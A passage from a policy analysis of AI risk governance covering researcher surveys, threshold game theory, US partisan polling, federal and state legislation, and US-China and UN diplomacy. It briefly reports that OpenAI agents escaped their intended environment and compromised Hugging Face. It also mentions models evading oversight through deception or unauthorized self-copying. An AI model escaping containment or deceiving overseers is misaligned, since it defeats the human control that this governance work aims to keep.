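These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The evidence suggests that researchers widely believe the risk is not zero, but not that they agree it is large or should come first.

Researchers also disagree about whether to ask for probabilities at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of "AI-doomers", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. It also says that 15 percent of the researchers it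 contacted responded, compared with 4 percent for its critics' survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts has the better case on sampling, but a better sample does not make respondents good at forecasting.

Experts also disagree when asked about a shorter period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 27 percent selected, followed by the centralization of power at 24 percent.

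Opinion may be moving, however. Sandle (2026) reported on November 7, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Slowing and stopping are very different policies, so the researchers are still far from agreeing on a measure. But the survey suggests that they can agree on a direction without first agreeing on a probability.

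### How well the game fits

The history of nuclear weapons complicates this theory, because the superpowers limited their missiles even though nuclear risk had unknown thresholds too. Nobody knew how many burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, or how many states could have nuclear weapons before one of them used them. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, told Barrett about a brief speculation some fifty years earlier that the atmosphere could tolerate only so many nuclear explosions before a final one killed all life on the surface. Schelling recalled that if anyone could establish the limit, it would be a great idea to set off enough explosions to come close to it, because then nobody would dare to use a nuclear weapon. The superpowers never had a known threshold like that.

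The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles without knowing the threshold for catastrophe, partly because their agreements did not depend on it. Each government benefited directly when the other had fewer missiles aimed at it, and only two governments had to agree. In Barrett's model, a treaty among three or fewer countries can achieve full cooperation even when there is no catastrophe to fear. An unknown threshold is therefore a weaker explanation for the lack of an American-Chinese deal on AI than for the lack of a worldwide one.

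A Treasury official's remark in September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell which game governments are playing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a coordination game, that is a sensible reason not to pause first, and good evidence that China would pause should change the US decision. In a prisoners' dilemma, the United States would be tempted to continue even if China stopped.

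Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cheating less attractive. If all ten states in the example are spending 15, a state that stops gains 10.5 at first, because it saves 15 and adds 4.5 to its own expected losses. If the others then stop too, it is worse off by 15 in every later round. But according to Barrett, the threat to stop has to be credible. The nine others would also lose 15 each by carrying it out, so they would rather forgive the offender and renegotiate. A state that expects this can cheat. Repetition probably helps most when governments can see a violation early and respond in proportion, as they could with missile silos. It does not help after a violation that leads to extinction, because there is no later round.

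Repeated dealings also give governments time to learn where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warning signals may come late, prove false, or narrow the range of possible thresholds too little to change anyone's incentives. AI may already have had some warning signals. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident changed one developer's plans, but it did not give other developers and governments a number for the threshold that they could agree on.

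A state that holds back on AI also gives up new medicines, economic growth and perhaps an advantage over its rivals, so the sacrifice is probably a bigger problem than it was for nuclear weapons. Suppose a state gives up 2 instead of 1 for each unit of restraint. The ten states can still cooperate if they know that the threshold is 100, because a state that leaves the agreement saves 20 but loses 30 in the disaster. But the widest range of uncertainty they can tolerate shrinks from 30 units to 15. If each unit takes 4, each state would have to give up 40 to prevent a loss of 30, so they would not cooperate even if they knew the threshold.

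Some forms of restraint demand little, however. In the experiment with a threshold between 100 and 200 and a fixed loss, 36 percent of players gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, while 30 percent gave none. By analogy, governments that cannot agree to pause AI development might still agree to test models or share information about accidents. Those measures are worthwhile, but no group in the experiment got past the threshold with cheap chips alone.

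Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that do not rely on fear of the catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a country could lose more by refusing to join than it gained from free riding. Such a penalty works wherever the natural threshold lies. Governments could also choose an artificial threshold for AI, such as a red line forbidding one specific capability or use, but they would have to penalize crossing it themselves.

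## Why shared worry does not become cross-party agreement in the United States

Most Democrats and most Republicans want stricter rules for AI, but Congress has not passed them. In a survey of October 1 to 5, 2026, 66 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen, whose polls tend to show better results for Republicans, got a similar result. In its mid-September survey of 1,074 likely voters, 64 percent said the government needs to regulate AI and 26 percent preferred to let the free market decide, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control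 Of U.S. House* (2026) found later that month that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

People also agree on some specific measures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), based on surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, found that large majorities of both parties favor a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, 68 percent supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release, according to Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*.

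### Slowing down and falling behind

Voters in both parties worry about AI, but they move apart when a question includes a cost, especially losing ground to China. A Politico poll shows this pattern. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk. That total was only ten points higher among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 than among people who had voted for Donald Trump, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

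The same people then chose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by 4 (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Politico also asked whether slowing down and potentially falling behind other countries would be acceptable. Respondents were split, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the American lead (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

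A Fox News poll of voters in May found a similar division over whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently (*Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 2026). The parties are also divided over data centers (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026). The table gives the results by party.

| Question | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
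|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more regulation of AI | Navigator, October | 74% | 61% |
| Supports government review of top models before release | AI Policy Institute | 76% | 64% |
| Thinks AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% |
| Sees at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September, 2,064 adults | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
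| Would pause development | Politico, September | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| Would continue development | Politico, September | 28% of Harris voters | 40% of Trump voters |
| Would coordinate regulation with other countries | Fox News, May | about 60% | about 40% |
| Opposes new data centers in their area | Annenberg, February–March, 1,330 adults | 57% | 38% |

These questions differ too much to compare the gaps exactly. Most Republicans support general regulation and reviewing models, but there is no Republican majority for pausing or working with other governments. An international agreement on AI would probably need those last two measures.

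### Different harms, different remedies

AI risk is diffuse, so people can worry about different harms. Navigator asked people to choose their top two concerns from a list. Safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, was chosen by 44 percent. Another 35 percent chose economic harm, and the same share chose social harm, such as fake content and students failing to learn. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of adults were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

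People who all tell a pollster they want more AI regulation may still want different policies, because they fear different harms. Suppose Congress ordered a one-year pause in training the largest models. Someone who fears extinction might be relieved. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks would gain little, because companies could keep improving their existing software. A parent worried about chatbots would still have the same chatbots at home. Someone who mainly fears China would think the pause made the country less safe.

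The parties also differ in how much they fear some of these harms. In the Annenberg survey, 37 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties gave similar priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, as Labow reports, but differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries.

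Politicians' remedies vary just as widely. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a June issue of the newsletter Transformer, describes several. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a public wealth fund that would take half of the major AI companies' stock. Senator Elizabeth Warren was pursuing a tax on data centers, and Senator Ron Wyden a levy to help displaced workers. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted to stop the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI. Some of these measures could coexist, but a legislator who supports one has no particular reason to support another.

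Some worries about AI divide the parties. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", because conservatives feared that companies were building left-wing views into them. Democrats are more likely to support checking AI systems for discrimination. One side may see an audit as protection against bias while the other sees it as censorship.

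Democrats and Republicans disagreed about remedies before the current alarm over AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Officials from the two parties had similar expectations about most of AI's effects. Among all officials, 83 percent expected more surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. But Democrats gave more support to a broad range of policies, including higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules and audits of AI used in hiring. Familiar disagreements about the role of government are enough to explain this difference.

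The study is also evidence that party views can change. The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43 percent to 68 percent in one year, while the Democratic share rose from 75 percent to 84 percent. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. These were local officials, and most did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, so their answers did not commit them to any action.

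Voters of both parties support several specific safeguards, so the range of harms can't fully explain why there is no law. However, pollsters usually ask about each safeguard separately, while Congress votes on bills that combine many provisions. Voters may also change their minds once their party takes a position. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that on polarized issues, people tend to follow their own side's politicians and rely less on the arguments.

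### Which party voters trust

In September and early October, pollsters got very different answers when they asked which party would handle AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican lead, the party's only lead on any issue in that poll. Quinnipiac found a clear Democratic lead. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) also found a Democratic lead, but many more people chose neither party.

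| Poll (2026) | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Named neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, released September 15 | voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac, released September 29 | registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator, October 1–5 | adults | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Much of the difference between the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results comes from the answers each poll offered. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and 39 percent did. In Quinnipiac's poll, people had to volunteer that they saw no difference, and only 13 percent did. People with no real preference will often pick a party if the question seems to require it. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

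The answer choices the polls offered do not explain which party led. The Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls both got most respondents to choose a party, yet Republicans led by two points in one and trailed by 13 in the other. Events may explain some of the difference. The Times/Siena poll came out on September 15, when Trump had just begun attacking AI "doomers", so many respondents may not have known where he stood. Within a week, Rasmussen found a significant Democratic advantage. But AP-NORC found almost a tie at the end of the month, so a steady shift toward the Democrats does not explain the results either.

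The simplest explanation is that many people had no firm opinion. Navigator found that Republicans' views of AI itself went from evenly split to favorable by 15 points between September and October. Voters also had little clear guidance from the parties. Rothschild describes Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes", other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as lacking a unified plan.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) suggests why parties have not taken advantage of AI as an issue, even though so many voters trust nobody on it. The paper reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy, attributed to a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. Participants then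 said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

The statements changed people's opinions but did not make them more active. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also drew people toward the middle, because each had more effect on those who had started with the opposite view. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which look for polarizing issues, have not built their platforms around AI. Their statements were about jobs and growth, so a warning of extinction might have a different effect. They also ran the experiment well before the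 alarms of 2026.

AI's low rank among voters' priorities has also given politicians little reason to hurry, although this is changing. Around the beginning of June, The Argument (2026) found that only 6 percent of 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Navigator found that the share of respondents who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, but only to 21 percent.

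### State laws and the price of a federal bill

Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. AI companies generally prefer one national standard, and some Republicans agree. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, has become the most contentious part of any AI bill.

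In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also opposed a Utah AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, who complained that "an unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from dealing with their own problems. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that some of Trump's supporters blamed David Sacks, then his adviser on AI. Voters do not seem to be the source of this conflict. According to the same article, 59 percent of Trump voters and 51 percent of Harris voters wanted the federal government to set the rules, and only about a quarter of each group wanted to leave them to the states.

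The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and have the center license independent auditors. Each developer of the most advanced models would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether that plan was adequate against catastrophic risks. The draft would let a company ignore the auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would make that advice binding.

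In return, the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people deploy them. It would also write existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and extend a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

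The publication Transformer called the bill the best AI safety bill yet, but several AI safety groups opposed it. Critics feared that it would override some state laws protecting children without replacing them, and prevent states from tightening their safety rules if AI became more dangerous. Some senior Republicans thought the override was too narrow. The policy analyst Anton Leicht defended the compromise because it would start building the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and waiting for a friendlier Congress could waste time. House Democrats signaled strong opposition because they did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and House Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too.

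Presidents from Nixon to Obama offered hawkish senators more weapons spending in exchange for supporting a nuclear treaty. Most doves could accept this because the treaty's limits stayed in place. Preemption is harder to accept for people who want stricter AI rules, because they have won most of their victories in the states and the bill would require them to give up some of those gains in exchange for a federal system that does not exist yet.

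### The June executive order

Trump's own administration was divided. In early June he signed an executive order that he had withdrawn at the last minute the week before. It created a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Transformer reported that Trump's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived the order, although Sacks had tried to stop it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the order a mistake and thought it would lead to a licensing system.

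He soon had some evidence for his view. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

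So an administration that opposes AI regulation has restricted particular models more directly than Congress has. It needed no Democratic votes to do so, but the next president could reverse the policy just as easily. Legislators also can't readily judge the policy. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

### From the September warnings to the midterms

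In September, Coxon's resignation and calls for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk increased the pressure on Congress. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick way forward. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that a few senators were also trying to act, but that by September 16 there was almost no chance of action before the elections.

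*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) describes dozens of bills, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Ortutay and Sanders say he opposes a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage. In late September, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on household electricity bills.

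At a summit with technology companies, Trump argued that they should "self-regulate", and he signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had called for a slowdown a month earlier, but safety advocates considered its bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was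 "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

The Democrats did well in the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. With the midterms over, House Democrats no longer have to worry about helping Republicans in that election. But Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the Democrats will need either his signature or many Republican votes.

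### Unusual alliances

Some people who rarely agree have taken the same positions on AI. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Obama's national security adviser, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill to require federal testing of advanced AI. Byron Donalds, then the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, disagreed with Trump about overriding state AI laws, which put him on the same side as many Democrats.

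The alliances in favor of building are equally odd. Labor unions, which usually support Democrats, helped defeat restrictions on data centers in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, according to Transformer. In the same week that Sanders proposed taking half of AI companies' stock, senior Trump officials discussed having the government acquire stakes in them. Altman had raised the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily.

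So far, such alliances have been better at blocking legislation than at passing it. The 99 senators who voted against the moratorium on state AI laws could do so for different reasons, such as protecting children, musicians, consumers or states' rights. To write a federal law, they would have to agree on which of these to protect. Still, the alliances suggest that AI has not become a settled partisan issue like abortion, with each party on a predictable side.

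### Money and economic interests

Another explanation is that companies and investors with a great deal to lose have prevented agreement. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation and can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and is separate from the London polling firm. These early commitments are not totals for the campaign, but they suggest that opponents of strict rules began with much more money.

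The money does not divide neatly by party. In June both networks planned to support the same Republican congressman, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. OpenAI said it did not direct Leading the Future, and Altman defended Brockman's donations as a way to "fight back" against competitors. Part of this looks like AI companies fighting a commercial rivalry through elections.

Many people besides donors have economic interests in AI. In May, Axios (2026) reported that 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year, while 32 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats expected it to harm their careers and wages. Legislators may vote against strict rules because of construction jobs or competition with China, whether or not they have received a donation.

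Industry money probably explains the content of AI bills better than the failure to pass them. In June OpenAI called for mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but said the evaluators should not have the power to block a release. Anthropic's draft made blocking a release difficult. If companies could decide what Congress passed, it might have passed a bill with similar limits. Companies' support may even make a bill less attractive, since 74 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An election five months away also gave House Democrats a reason to oppose the Obernolte–Trahan bill that had nothing to do with donors.

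## What states have agreed on AI

Since 2023 governments have signed statements that cover most kinds of AI risk, from bioweapons to unemployment, but few of these statements oblige them to do anything. Almost none of the United States' agreements with other countries on AI are treaties, so almost none have gone to the Senate. Presidents have therefore not had to bargain with hawkish senators, as they did over nuclear weapons. But the current president or a later one can drop these non-treaty agreements without anyone's approval.

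### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They were especially concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

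At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, the United States and China, though rivals, both signed a declaration acknowledging the risk of losing control of AI. The declaration required little of them, since each government would make its own policies and the signatories noted that their approaches might differ. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models for safety.

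The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific, naming models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work out shared thresholds for when such risks become severe. China attended but did not sign. Separately, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

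France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". The summit's statement was mostly about access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy use, and it set no thresholds. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security.

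The New Delhi declaration, from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, drew the most signatures. It called for secure and trustworthy AI in general terms, relied on voluntary measures, and devoted much of its text to spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries.

| Summit | Risks and problems emphasized | Signatories | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | 28 countries and the EU | None |
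| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Help with chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, market concentration, jobs, energy use | About 60 countries and organizations | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access, energy use, security in general terms | Nearly 90 countries and organizations | None of the leading AI powers |

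Over these 27 months the number of signatories roughly tripled, while catastrophic risk almost disappeared from the texts. Two governments that had signed the more specific Seoul text did not sign the vague Paris one, so vaguer wording does not reliably attract signatures. A new administration in Washington explains the American refusal better than the wording does. AI risk is diffuse, which probably does more to explain the change of subject than the number of signatures. Britain could hold a summit about catastrophe, France one about investment and the public interest, and India one about development, and all three were recognizably about AI.

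### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have also held direct talks. In November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco. They agreed only to hold talks on AI, although the press had reported that they would ban some military uses, according to Trivium China's *From slogging to dialoguing*. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the meeting produced no joint statement or concrete decisions. The governments later promised a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years.

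On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. It is the clearest commitment about AI that the United States and China have made, and probably the easiest for them to keep. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge in 2022, and no leader has an obvious reason to give that decision to a machine. The two presidents did not say how either country could check that the other was keeping the commitment, or whether an AI system may advise the person who decides.

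Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the official talks. China's foreign ministry announced on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements.

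When Xi visited Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's new term for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions.

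Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, weeks before they agreed on the test ban, so an emergency channel can come before a limit on weapons. But a president in 1963 hardly needed a definition of a nuclear emergency. With AI, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

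Trump's position hardly changed. Around the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by October 2, a week after Xi left, he had rejected those calls and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

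The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. At the wider Asia-Pacific meeting there, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

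This would go well beyond the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons. But Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate a rule about any military decision but might comply with one about major actions. The evidence for the agreement is also one-sided. In the official Chinese account of the meeting, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but he says nothing about military decisions. Such accounts are selective, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong. But unlike in 2024, the two governments have no matching statements to hold each other to.

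### Whether the dialogue has met

Chinese and US officials met for the AI dialogue at least once before the presidents formally announced it. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that a "first dialogue" on AI took place during trade consultations in the United States shortly before the September summit. That explains why both governments described the November session as the "next" exchange. The ministry's count does not include the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

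There is no clear evidence that the November session took place. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the same plans. But neither Bessent's later account nor the Chinese one mentions a separate expert session. Writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24, five days after the presidents met, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. The presidents evidently discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that conversation was not the technical dialogue they had promised.

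Abiri also points out that an incident channel only works after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods also dealt with the period before release, but it would not have required any developer to use those methods.

### Warnings in both countries

Influential people in both countries now express the kind of fear thought necessary for an agreement. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November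 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay in *Qiushi*, a party journal, weakens the view Smith held in September that China is not properly scared of AI, though it is not a policy, and Chinese officials can have other reasons to stress the dangers of a technology in which American companies lead. Party officials who read the journal for guidance can now treat extinction as a respectable subject.

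In the United States, about 1,337 people, most of them employees of leading AI companies, signed an appeal titled *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. They included the chief executive of Anthropic and senior scientists from OpenAI and Google. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

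The appeal's signatories want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but do not ask them to do so yet. They say this option does not exist today because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On this account, even people who already believe in the danger need a way to act together. The signatories are describing their own employers, so they know this pressure well, but it also gives them a convenient reason to continue.

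In early September, President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Later that month, President Xi told his hosts in Washington that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes both presidents and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who studied how the Senate ratifies arms treaties. She said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

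### Autonomous weapons and the UN panel

Weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision are a much narrower subject than AI as a whole. They have no civilian use and are easy to picture. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for 13 years, under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on the issue, with Russia voting against, but its resolutions are not binding.

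On November 21, 2026, the members of the convention agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Either country could have blocked the decision, so the agreement is real progress, though it mainly sets a timetable.

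The UN has moved faster on the science of AI than on weapons. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarize the evidence without prescribing policies. The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

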